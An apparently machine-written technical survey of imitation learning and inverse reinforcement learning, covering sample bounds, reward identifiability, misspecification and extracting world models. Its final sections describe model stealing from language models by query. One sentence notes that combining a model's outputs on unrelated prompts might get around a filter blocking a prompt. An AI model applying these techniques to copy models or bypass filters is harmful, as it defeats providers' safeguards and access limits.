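Less variation in the expert's return helps because the critic has to estimate its average. If every delivery had the same return, one demonstration would give the average exactly for any given reward. The table gives the requirements for a gap of 5% of the largest return, with H = 100, a million functions in every class, and c = c′ = 50.

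| | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-AIL | 5,500 | 5.5 billion |
| MB-AIL, returns vary as much as possible | 1,700 | 85,000 |
| MB-AIL, standard deviation of 5% | 290 | 15,000 |

The comparison makes MB-AIL look somewhat better than it should. Its theorem assumes that rewards and dynamics stay the same throughout the episode, while OPT-AIL's allows them to differ at every decision. The two coefficients also measure different things. A model that predicts camera images may need a class with far more than a million candidates.

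Randomness in the environment affects cloning and adversarial imitation differently. Suppose the expert always takes the lift, but the lift's arrival time is random. A cloning learner only has to learn to take the lift, so the number of demonstrations it needs still grows as 1/ε. The adversarial learner has to estimate average totals that depend on when the lift arrives, so the number it needs grows as 1/ε². Li and colleagues conclude that cloning suits simple deterministic experts in complicated, random environments, while adversarial imitation suits tasks where few rewards are plausible. If there is only one candidate reward, the adversarial learner needs no demonstrations.

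They also prove lower bounds for any imitation method on a specially built family of tasks. The number of demonstrations must be at least of order σ_E²/ε², which matches MB-AIL except for the factor log|F|. The amount of practice must be at least of order σ²·(log|P|)²·e^(−n)/ε², where n is the number of demonstrations. They conclude that MB-AIL's use of practice is nearly optimal when demonstrations are scarce. But e^(−n) is already about two in a billion for 20 demonstrations, so the bound gives almost no information about how much practice is necessary with more than a handful of demonstrations.

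### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues compared four methods on simulated walking robots, using 64 demonstrations and averaging over three training runs. The table shows returns.

| | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

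All three adversarial methods beat cloning on every robot. MB-AIL also needed fewer practice steps than OPT-AIL, with about 60,000 against 210,000 on Hopper, 120,000 against 320,000 on Walker2d and 90,000 against 220,000 on Humanoid. The two methods didn't perform equally well on Humanoid, however, where OPT-AIL reached only about a third of the expert's return. All of these step counts are far below what the theorems require, so the experiments don't test the bounds directly.

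A further experiment tested whether rewards are simpler than policies. Halving the width of MB-AIL's reward network from 256 to 128 units barely changed the return, while shrinking the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer cut the return from about 4,170 to 705. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward class is smaller. The results fit that interpretation, but they also show that the learner must still be able to represent a good policy even when the reward is simple.

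### Cutting the cost of practice

Even 60,000 steps can be too many for a robot working among people. Regularisation can reduce the practice needed by adding penalties that keep the critic and the policy from changing too sharply. GAIL already rewards the policy for staying random. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a method with two penalties, one on large rewards and one on departures from a reference policy, such as a cloned one. For fixed penalties, the required numbers of demonstrations and practice episodes both grow only as 1/ε, even if the expert randomises.

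However, ε here measures the gap in an objective that includes the penalties, so a small ε doesn't guarantee that the learner earns nearly as much as the expert. Removing this bias requires shrinking the penalties along with ε. The bounds grow as the penalties shrink, so making the penalties proportional to ε brings back the 1/ε² rate. The reward penalty also only partly prevents the critic from overfitting. It limits the size of the rewards for memorised images, but it doesn't force similar images to receive similar rewards. The practical version of OPT-AIL addresses this by penalising rewards that change steeply with the input.

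Several experiments have found that starting from a cloned policy barely helps, because the policy gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the critic, which starts with random rewards and so trains the cloned policy towards an arbitrary goal. In their bound for lookup tables, the error from the initial reward shrinks as 1/K, so it matters most early in training.

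Their solution, CoPT-AIL, uses the cloned policy π to initialise the critic as well, with log π(a|x) as the first reward. This works if the expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, where Q includes a bonus for acting randomly. With V as the matching state value, the Bellman equation gives

log πₕ(a|x) = Qₕ(x, a) − Vₕ(x) = r(x, a) + (average of Vₕ₊₁ over next states) − Vₕ(x).

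Over a whole episode, the V terms cancel except for the value at the start, which is the same for every policy. Using the expert's log-probabilities as the reward therefore gives the same differences in return between policies as the true reward, even though the two rewards may look very different. CoPT-AIL outperformed existing adversarial methods in experiments. Its justification doesn't cover a fully deterministic expert, because the log-probability of any action the expert never takes is minus infinity.

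## Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, which the learner can use to plan when circumstances change. For example, a policy cloned from an expert navigating a building only reproduces what the expert did there. If a corridor closes, the learner needs a reward function that captures the expert's goal to plan another route.

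To infer a reward, the learner has to assume how the expert's actions depend on it. Most of the theory assumes that the expert is either optimal, always taking an action with the highest action value, or exponential, taking each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its action value. The results below assume that we know which kind of expert we have. Even then, behaviour in one environment rarely determines the reward.

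### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot's task never ends and the discount γ is 0.9. There are only two rooms, a store and a mail room. From the store, corridor A leads to the mail room and corridor B loops back to the store. In the mail room, the robot can wait or leave for the store. The expert takes corridor A and then waits in the mail room forever. All three of these rewards make that behaviour optimal:

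| | Corridor A | Corridor B | Wait | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 9 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The zero reward makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The last row comes from the true reward by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number c(x) for each state, and replace r(x, a) with

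r(x, a) + c(x) − γ·(average of c over next states).

In the table, c is 0 in the store and −10 in the mail room. Over an episode, the c terms cancel except at the start, just as the V terms did for CoPT-AIL. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The true and shaped rewards rank all policies identically in the original layout, but that changes if builders swap the far ends of the corridors, so that B leads to the mail room and A loops back to the store. Under the true reward, the best plan is then to take B and wait, which is worth 9 points. Under the shaped reward, the robot gets 9 points every time it enters corridor A, so it circles there forever and earns nothing under the true reward.

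### What the exponential rule adds

Seeing an optimal expert take the lift tells us only that the lift is at least as good as the stairs. If an exponential expert takes the lift 88% of the time and the stairs 12%, we also learn that the lift's action value is higher by log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. This rules out the zero reward, under which the expert would choose uniformly at random.

For an exponential expert, log π(a|x) is the action's advantage, Q(x, a) − V(x), where Q includes a bonus for acting randomly. Solving the equation from CoPT-AIL for the reward, with discounting added, gives

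r(x, a) = log π(a|x) + V(x) − γ·(average of V over next states).

We can learn π from the recordings, but not V. Any choice of V gives a reward that produces exactly the observed action probabilities, and any two such rewards differ by potential shaping. With 500 states and four actions, the reward has 2,000 unknown values. The action probabilities impose 1,500 independent constraints, leaving 500 degrees of freedom.

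Setting V to zero gives log π, the reward that CoPT-AIL starts from. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that cloning is therefore enough for an engineer who only wants to compare policies under the old dynamics and discount.

The scale of the reward can't be recovered from choices either. Doubling both an expert's rewards and the weight it places on acting randomly, called the temperature, would leave its behaviour unchanged. The temperature therefore has to be part of the known decision rule.

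### Normalisations and second environments

A normalisation supplies the missing information about V, for example by stating that one action in each state earns nothing. In the two-room task, an exponential expert with the true reward takes corridor A 66.5% of the time and waits 84.4% of the time. Suppose we know that corridor B and leaving both earn nothing. Setting their rewards to zero in the formula gives

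0 = log 0.335 + V(store) − 0.9·V(store), so V(store) = 10.94,

0 = log 0.156 + V(mail room) − 0.9·V(store), so V(mail room) = 11.70.

With these values, the formula gives a reward of 0 for corridor A and 1 for waiting, which is the true reward.

However, the normalisation has to be correct. If we assume instead that corridor B and waiting earn nothing, the same probabilities give 9 points for corridor A and −10 for leaving, which is the shaped reward that fails after the building work. We can't determine which assumption is wrong from more recordings of the old layout, because both rewards fit them perfectly.

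Watching the same expert in a second environment can replace the normalisation. In the old layout, shaping adds c(store) − 0.9·c(mail room) to the reward for corridor A. In the new layout, where A loops back, it adds 0.1·c(store). The mail room's actions lead to the same places in both layouts, so c must be the same function in both. The two amounts then agree only if c is equal in the two rooms. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to every reward, which is harmless in an endless task. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments are enough in general.

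### Classification and a few regressions

When states are camera images, the learner can't solve for V one state at a time. GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, uses function approximation for both the policy and a function that plays the role of V. The user supplies a normalisation, which sets the average reward in each state x, under a reference distribution μ of actions, to a known number g(x). For example, if μ always picks waiting and g is zero, the reward for waiting is zero in every state.

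1. **Classification.** The learner trains a policy to predict the expert's actions and takes the logarithm of its probabilities, u(x, a). Any cloning method will do.
2. **Regression.** The learner starts with Q = 0. For each recorded step from x to x′, it computes the target u(x, a) − g(x) + γ·(average of Q(x′, ·) under μ), and fits a new Q to these targets. It repeats this several times.
3. **Subtraction.** The recovered reward is Q(x, a) − (average of Q(x, ·) under μ) + g(x).

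This Q is not the expert's action value. Its average under μ equals the negative of the missing V, so the third step restates the earlier formula. The learner doesn't need a simulator, because the recordings contain the next states.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the typical error of the recovered reward on the expert's own states and actions is at most

√(C₁·C₂)/(1−γ) · [ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p·n))].

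Here n is the number of recorded steps, d_Q and d_π measure the sizes of the two function classes, and p is the smallest probability the expert gives any action. The misspecification term ε is zero if every regression target that the exact log-probabilities could produce lies in the class for Q. C₁ is the largest ratio between the probabilities that μ and the expert give an action, and C₂ also measures how well the recordings cover the states that μ would reach.

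Suppose γ = 0.99, both classes have size 50, p is 1%, and the expert takes the reference action only 10% of the time in some states. Then C₁ is 10 and C₂ is at least 10. Even with ε = 0, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 600 billion recorded steps.

In simulations with 200 recorded episodes and a rare reference action, GenPQR had a mean squared error of 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns V only from steps where the expert took the reference action. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The reference action earned zero reward in all of these tests, as the normalisation assumes, so they provide little evidence about how GenPQR performs when that assumption is wrong.

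### Faster rates for linear rewards

A small reward class can also remove the ambiguity. If the reward is a weighted sum of 50 features, a shaped version of it may not be a weighted sum of those features. The choice of features, rather than the data, then rules out the shaped version.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse linear rewards and an exponential expert. The learner knows the dynamics and can compute the best policy for any weights. It picks the weights that minimise

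(best return under these weights, including the bonus for randomness) − (expert's average reward under these weights).

This problem is convex, so standard methods can find the minimum. If the dynamics are deterministic, it is equivalent to cloning with the log loss over the policies that the candidate rewards produce.

Earlier error bounds for this approach shrank as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over episodes. This divergence is at least D². With d features, deterministic dynamics and a realisable reward, it averages about d/(2n) for large n, which is 0.025 for 50 features and 1,000 demonstrations. By the argument for experts that randomise, the gap in return is then at most about 0.16R.

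The theorem has three main conditions:

- **Known temperature.** The learner must know how random the expert is for a given difference in value.
- **Curvature in every direction.** Any change in the weights must change the best policy. If the lift is nearly always the fastest route, a reward for speed and a reward for using the lift produce almost the same behaviour, and the curvature in that direction is tiny. The theorem bounds the squared error multiplied by the curvature, so where the curvature is 0.01, the squared error can be 100 times as large as where it is 1.
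- **Enough demonstrations.** The fast rate holds only above a minimum n. With 100 decisions, 50 features of length at most 1, deterministic dynamics, and temperature and smallest curvature both equal to 1, the minimum is about six million, ignoring constants. A version without this minimum has larger constants.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, under deterministic dynamics, no method can improve on this rate for estimating the weights by more than logarithmic factors. With random dynamics, nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can reach the best possible rate. If the true reward is outside the class, some error remains no matter how many demonstrations are available.

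For imitation in an unchanged environment, inverse reinforcement learning has no general advantage in rate over cloning, because cloning with a policy class of 50 weights also has an error of order d/n. The choice between them depends on whether 50 numbers describe the expert's reward or the expert's policy better.

### Scoring candidate rewards

When the expert is optimal, the set of rewards that explain the behaviour (the feasible set) is larger, and theorists have tried to estimate all of it. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that this is intractable in large problems, even when the rewards and dynamics are linear.

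The proof uses a problem with only one decision. Suppose the robot either hands over each kind of parcel or leaves it at the door, and the single feature is 1 for handing over. If the expert hands over every kind, any weight from 0 to 1 explains its behaviour. If it leaves even one kind at the door, only a weight of 0 explains it. The learner therefore has to see the expert's choice for every kind of parcel, although one exception among millions barely affects the return.

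Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a score. For a candidate reward r, the score is

(best possible return under r) − (expert's return under r).

A score of zero means r is in the feasible set. In their example, an expert who could have a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One candidate reward assigns these 0.99, 1 and 0, and another assigns them 0, 1 and 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both. But their scores are 0.01 and 1, which shows the first is nearly right.

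CATY-IRL first explores the environment without a reward, until it can plan well for any reward it is later given. For each candidate reward, it estimates the best return by planning and the expert's return by averaging the candidate's rewards over the demonstrations. It accepts the candidate if the two estimates differ by less than a threshold. The number of samples it needs depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

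As in feature matching, 1,000 demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's return under one candidate reward to within about 4 points out of 100. Exploration takes far more episodes, on the order of H⁵·d·(d + log(1/δ))/ε² for linear dynamics with d features, or about a trillion for H = 100, d = 50 and ε = 5 points.

A low score doesn't show that a candidate is the expert's reward. The zero reward always scores zero, and dividing any reward by 100 divides its score by 100, so a user has to fix the scale before comparing candidates. The score also gives no information about actions the expert didn't take. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup leaves the score unchanged, even though it would matter in a shop that had run out of muffins.

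### Does a recovered reward transfer?

Villin and colleagues give a precise condition for a reward to transfer to a new environment, assuming linear rewards and an exponential expert. Each environment reveals the reward weights only in certain directions, which they call its identifiable subspace. Changes to the weights in other directions, such as shaping, don't affect behaviour in that environment. A reward transfers if the training environments together reveal every direction that affects behaviour in the new one.

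If they don't, part of the loss never disappears. With N demonstrations in total, and ignoring logarithms, the loss in the new environment is at most of order

d*·d_U/N + g·B².

Here d_U is the number of directions that the training environments reveal, d* is a similar measure that also allows for noise in the demonstrations, and B is the maximum length of the weight vector. g measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on the directions that training did not reveal. More demonstrations in the same environments shrink only the first term.

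Villin and colleagues tested this on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments. The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the first column, all the training environments differed from each other about equally, and in the second, some were much more alike than others.

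| | Equally different | Unequally different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, all ten environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, the recovered reward transferred worse than the cloned policy. Learning a reward had an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

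For each demonstration, the learner in the first row chose the environment that would add the most information about poorly known directions. In a separate test with mazes, this rule often chose mazes that had no solution. If an exponential expert can't reach any goal and wanders at random, its behaviour shows that all the places it can reach are equally rewarding. The rule did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through all 100 mazes did with 100 demonstrations.

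A correct normalisation can replace the extra environments, but the learner still has to estimate the reward accurately in the states that matter for the new task. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner with expert recordings from one environment and non-expert recordings from a new one. Their guarantee requires the expert's recordings to cover the states that the best policy in the new environment would visit. The bound on the loss shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data of both kinds.

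They also compare estimating the reward first and then planning with it to solving for both together, which stops some errors in the reward estimate from carrying over into the planning. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the joint method cut the squared error of the estimated state values from 83 to 7, but the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

### Averaging over the feasible rewards

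A learner with only one environment and no trustworthy normalisation still has to choose a reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes the centroid, which is the average of all feasible rewards. Planning for the centroid minimises the average loss over the feasible set.

The feasible set is unbounded, so the average depends on where we cut it off. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but it makes some expert policies more likely than others before we have seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages that a reward produces, which treats all policies equally. The centroid then has a simple formula, apart from its scale:

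- **Optimal expert.** In states the expert visited, its own action earns 1 and every other action earns 0.
- **Exponential expert.** Every action earns log π(a|x), the reward with V = 0.

The first centroid is easy to estimate. If the expert visits 100 states, each in at least 1% of episodes, about 760 demonstrations are enough to identify it exactly with 95% confidence. This assumes that episodes have at least as many decisions as the environment has states.

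These formulas don't encode what the expert's actions were meant to achieve. In one test, Lazzati and Metelli moved the learner to a grid where every arrow key worked in reverse. Planning with the centroid mostly reproduced the expert's key presses, even though they now moved the agent in the opposite direction.

The two-room task shows how arbitrary the result can be. After the corridors are swapped, the centroid for an optimal expert gives 10 points for circling in corridor A and 9 for taking B and waiting, so the robot never delivers anything. The centroid for the exponential expert gives −4.1 for circling and −2.6 for taking B and waiting, so the robot happens to do the right thing. The centroid is a reasonable default when there is no other information, but it can't replace a second environment.

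### What a user can verify

A user who knows both environments can calculate how much loss the ambiguity in the reward might cause. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all feasible rewards. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary feasible reward and do not estimate the loss if it is the wrong one.

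In the two-room task with an optimal expert, suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, so that no return can exceed 10. After the swap, circling in corridor A could fall 9.9 points short of the best plan. Taking B and waiting could fall 5.7 points short, because the expert might get 1 point for entering corridor A and 0.47 for waiting. No other fixed choice of actions has a smaller worst case. A user can tell from the 5.7-point shortfall that the recordings are not enough for this change of layout. In large problems, the calculation can be too hard to carry out.

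Two other checks need no new demonstrations. If the user has a simulator of each environment, they can compute the identifiable subspaces from a random policy and see whether the new environment depends on directions that the old environments don't identify. The user can also recover the reward under several plausible normalisations and plan with each recovered reward in the new environment. If the plans agree, the choice of normalisation matters less.

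The most direct check is to watch the expert in the new environment and score the recovered reward there. After the corridors are swapped, an optimal expert takes B and waits. This earns nothing under the shaped reward, while circling in A would earn 90 points. That gap raises the shaped reward's score from 0 in the old layout to 90 in the new one, so one demonstration is enough to reject it.

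## Recovering goals, beliefs and whole models when the expert's reasoning is unknown

The guarantees for recovered rewards assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a goal into actions. People forget things, hold false beliefs and plan badly, and nobody can describe exactly how. A learner watching a person therefore has to infer the goal and the reasoning together.

### Three explanations of one choice

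Suppose a human operator steers the delivery robot to a spot where it can take the lift or the stairs. The lift earns nothing at the next decision and 8 points later. The stairs earn 1 point immediately and 5 points later. The operator always takes the stairs, even though the lift is worth 2 points more. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Lift, by the operator's reckoning | Stairs, by the operator's reckoning | Better choice for the operator |
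|---|---|---|---|
| Odd goal: using the stairs is worth 3 extra points to the operator | 8 | 9 | Stairs |
| False belief: the operator thinks the lift works only half the time | 4 | 6 | Lift |
| Planning error: the operator counts only the next decision | 0 | 1 | Lift |

Two experiments can separate these explanations, though more recordings of the same choice can't. If we convince the operator that the lift works, only the operator with the false belief switches to it. If the lift gives its 8 points immediately, only the short-sighted operator switches. However, this works only because we are considering just three explanations. An operator who ignores the evidence about the lift would behave just like one who loves stairs.

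### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the problem with no such list. They describe the expert's reasoning as a planner p, a function that turns any reward R into a policy. They assume the learner already knows the expert's policy π = p(R) in every state, so further recordings can't help. The learner has to split this policy into p and R.

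Without further assumptions, every reward is consistent with the expert's policy π, whatever π is, because the expert's planner might ignore the reward and always produce π. The learner therefore can't distinguish a reward R from its negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best policy earns 100 points, the worst earns 0 and the learner's earns y. The learner loses 100 − y points relative to the best policy if the true reward is R, and y points if it is −R, since the worst policy under R is then the best. These losses add up to 100, so one of them is at least 50 whatever the learner does. Lazzati and Metelli recommend planning for the worst case when the decision rule is known, but when it is unknown, this can't guarantee a loss below 50 points.

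The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The planner ignores the reward and always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else.
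- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else.

Any correct explanation produces π, so a program for it needs only a few extra instructions to output π, and a few more to turn π into any of the three absurd explanations. If these additions take 50 bits in total, each absurd explanation is at most 50 bits longer than the simplest correct one. Suppose the true planner and reward take 200 bits more than that simplest explanation. A prior that halves the weight for every extra bit then gives each absurd explanation at least 2¹⁵⁰ times the weight of the true one.

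A similar argument applies to the reversed reward. If p and R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward before applying p. The second pair takes only a few more bits to describe, so preferring simpler explanations barely helps to distinguish an expert who wants parcels delivered from one who wants them lost but acts as if it wanted them delivered.

These results hold for any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, but they give reasons to expect it. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's reasoning has to contain many such details. If the true explanation were short, a preference for simple explanations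 would no longer disfavour it, but would still not be enough to identify it.

### Adding assumptions and other evidence

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set would be enough to infer the rest from data.

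*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve the assumed decision rule. Researchers can add detail by hand, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did when they inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This would handle the lift example if the researchers had included the true explanation. Alternatively, the learner can estimate the decision rule from data.

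The second approach works best with tasks where the goal is known. An engineer could tell the operator how many points each delivery earns, record 50 deliveries, and train a model of how the operator plans for a given reward. If the engineer then changed the points, a model that ignores the reward or plans for its opposite would predict the operator's behaviour wrongly. The learner could use the trained model to interpret deliveries whose goal is unknown. But the engineer has to assume that the operator adopted the stated goal and reasons the same way when the goal is unknown to the learner.

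Asking the operator about the stairs also requires an assumption, because the answer is itself behaviour and helps only if the operator is honest and understands their own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Paul Christiano argues in the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that modelling human error is the central difficulty. With unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, we could predict everything they do, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, we would need to separate what they wanted from where they went wrong, and we can't tell from accurate predictions whether we have separated the two correctly.

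### Slightly wrong decision rules

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild departures from the assumed decision rule can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They give exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the rule before the error exceeds a chosen limit.

The exponential rule shows how this can happen. Suppose driving off the edge of the loading dock is worth 20 points less to the operator than stopping. Under the rule, the operator would drive off about once in 500 million decisions. But if the operator also presses the wrong button 1% of the time, the robot goes over the edge in about 1% of decisions, and a learner that doesn't allow for slips infers a difference of log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 points. It would infer almost the same number if the true difference were 1,000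 points, so the error in the reward has no upper limit, even though the assumed rule describes 99% of the operator's decisions correctly.

Rare actions are the weak point here, and often the ones an engineer most wants the robot to avoid. Allowing for slips would fix this example, but the learner then couldn't distinguish 20 points from 1,000, because both produce the same behaviour.

### Extracting a model of the environment

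Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a known environment and infers the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead choose the goals and infer the environment's transition probabilities from what the agent does.

Watching an agent pursue a single goal reveals little. If the operator in the first example had been fully rational and taken the lift, we would learn only that the lift works at least 75% of the time, because a 75% chance of 8 points is worth the same as the 6 points for the stairs. To find the exact probability, we have to vary the goal until the operator switches to the stairs.

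Suppose the lift arrives promptly with probability 0.7 after each call. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Turn left first, then call the lift ten times and have it arrive promptly at most r times.
- Turn right first, then call the lift ten times and have it arrive promptly more than r times.

| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Best first move |
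|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best first move changes at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. We only need the robot's first move for each value of r, so the robot never has to call the lift. The same procedure works for any other transition.

Real agents make mistakes. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in sequence that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of a transition is P, the estimate is off by at most

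√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.068. An agent with δ = 0.9 gives about the same accuracy if it can handle 1,001 sub-goals, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it does reasonably well on very long tasks. For a rare event with P = 0.001, however, the first agent's bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may encode nothing about the event.

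The theorem assumes a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the average error was low and shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This approach would be impractical in a building seen through a camera because there would be too many separate transitions.

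An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need such a model. To reach the mail room in one step, it has to know which action is most likely to lead there, but it makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can't narrow down any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

We can also use the same questions to recover an agent's beliefs if we assume that the agent plans well according to its own model of the world, rather than that it succeeds in the real one. An operator who thinks the lift works half the time would switch near r = 5. But this again relies on an assumption about the planner, since an operator who plans badly could switch in the same place while holding accurate beliefs. The original version avoids this problem because we can measure whether an agent achieves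 the goals we set. In either version, the result shows that a model can be recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses one to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate δ is below 1/2. An agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing.

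Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose an event has probability p = 0.3, and the agent can choose between making it happen on one try and having it fail to happen on s tries in a row. The second option has probability 34% for s = 3 and 24% for s = 4, so an optimal agent chooses it at s = 3 but chooses the first option at s = 4. This switch alone shows that p lies between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer sequences, the error shrinks roughly as log(n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

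The extension also covers agents that can't see the full state. Because the goals refer to the true state, such an agent may achieve one without noticing. In the proof, the best strategy after the first move is to wander at random, because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if goals reached later counted for less.

### Copying a model from its outputs

Reproducing an agent's behaviour doesn't require separating its goals from its beliefs. For a deployed language model, the passive method is to collect its texts and train on them, which is behavioural cloning. The active method is to choose the beginning of a text and see how the model continues it. Unlike DAgger, which queries the expert at states the learner has reached, this method lets the learner choose any beginning.

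This freedom matters, for example, when a model writes 1,000 random bits and then a final bit that should be 1 if certain secret positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The final bit is wrong 20% of the time. A few thousand texts contain enough information to identify the secret positions, but finding them requires learning parity with noise, the presumably intractable problem that underlies the cryptographic barrier for misspecified classes.

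The task is easy if the learner can choose the beginnings. The learner submits one string of 1,000 bits 60 times and records the most common final bit. It then flips one position of the string at a time and repeats the test. If the most common final bit changes, that position is part of the secret. The learner needs about 60,000 queries to find every secret position with a probability of more than 99.9%.

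*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) turns this advantage into a general guarantee. A language model can be described by a table with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation given that beginning. The table has rank S if every row is a weighted sum of the same S rows. The model with the hidden code has rank 2, because the beginning affects the continuation only through whether the count so far is odd or even.

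Their algorithm learns any model of rank S from sampled continuations of beginnings it chooses. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, the number of possible tokens, the length of the text and 1/η, where η is the largest allowed error in the probability of any event. The algorithm finds a small set of beginnings whose rows can be combined with weights to represent all the others, then generates text by updating the weights after each token. Small errors in the weights could grow exponentially over a long text, as compounding errors do in control. To prevent this, the algorithm solves an optimisation problem after each token to move its estimate back towards a valid distribution.

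### How close real language models come

Real models have a similar structure if the table contains logits, which are log probabilities shifted to average zero over all tokens. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured such tables for a wide range of models and found that low-rank tables approximate them well, with accuracy that barely changed as the tables grew. They could also generate a sensible answer to a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts, which might get around a filter that blocks the original prompt.

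In a second paper, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, give an efficient algorithm for models that are close enough to rank d. The learner can submit any text and receives the probability of every possible next token. Ignoring logarithms, the number of queries is of order

T¹³·d⁴·|Σ|⁴/ε⁴,

where T is the length of the text, |Σ| the number of tokens and ε the allowed error. This is polynomial, but for texts of 100 tokens the first factor alone is 10²⁶.

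The theorem also requires a much better approximation than real models provide. The average error of the rank-d table must be below a small constant times d^(−9.5). In the model that Golowich and colleagues measured, the error fell only as about d^(−0.1), so halving it required increasing the rank roughly 1,000-fold. However, a simplified version of the algorithm learned from a very small language model how to write short stories. The stories were readable but strange. In one, for example, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

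Many services don't reveal every probability. If a service returns only sampled text, the learner can estimate the probabilities by repeating each query, but the number of repetitions needed grows as e^(2λ), where λ is the size of the largest logit. For λ = 10, this factor is about 500 million.

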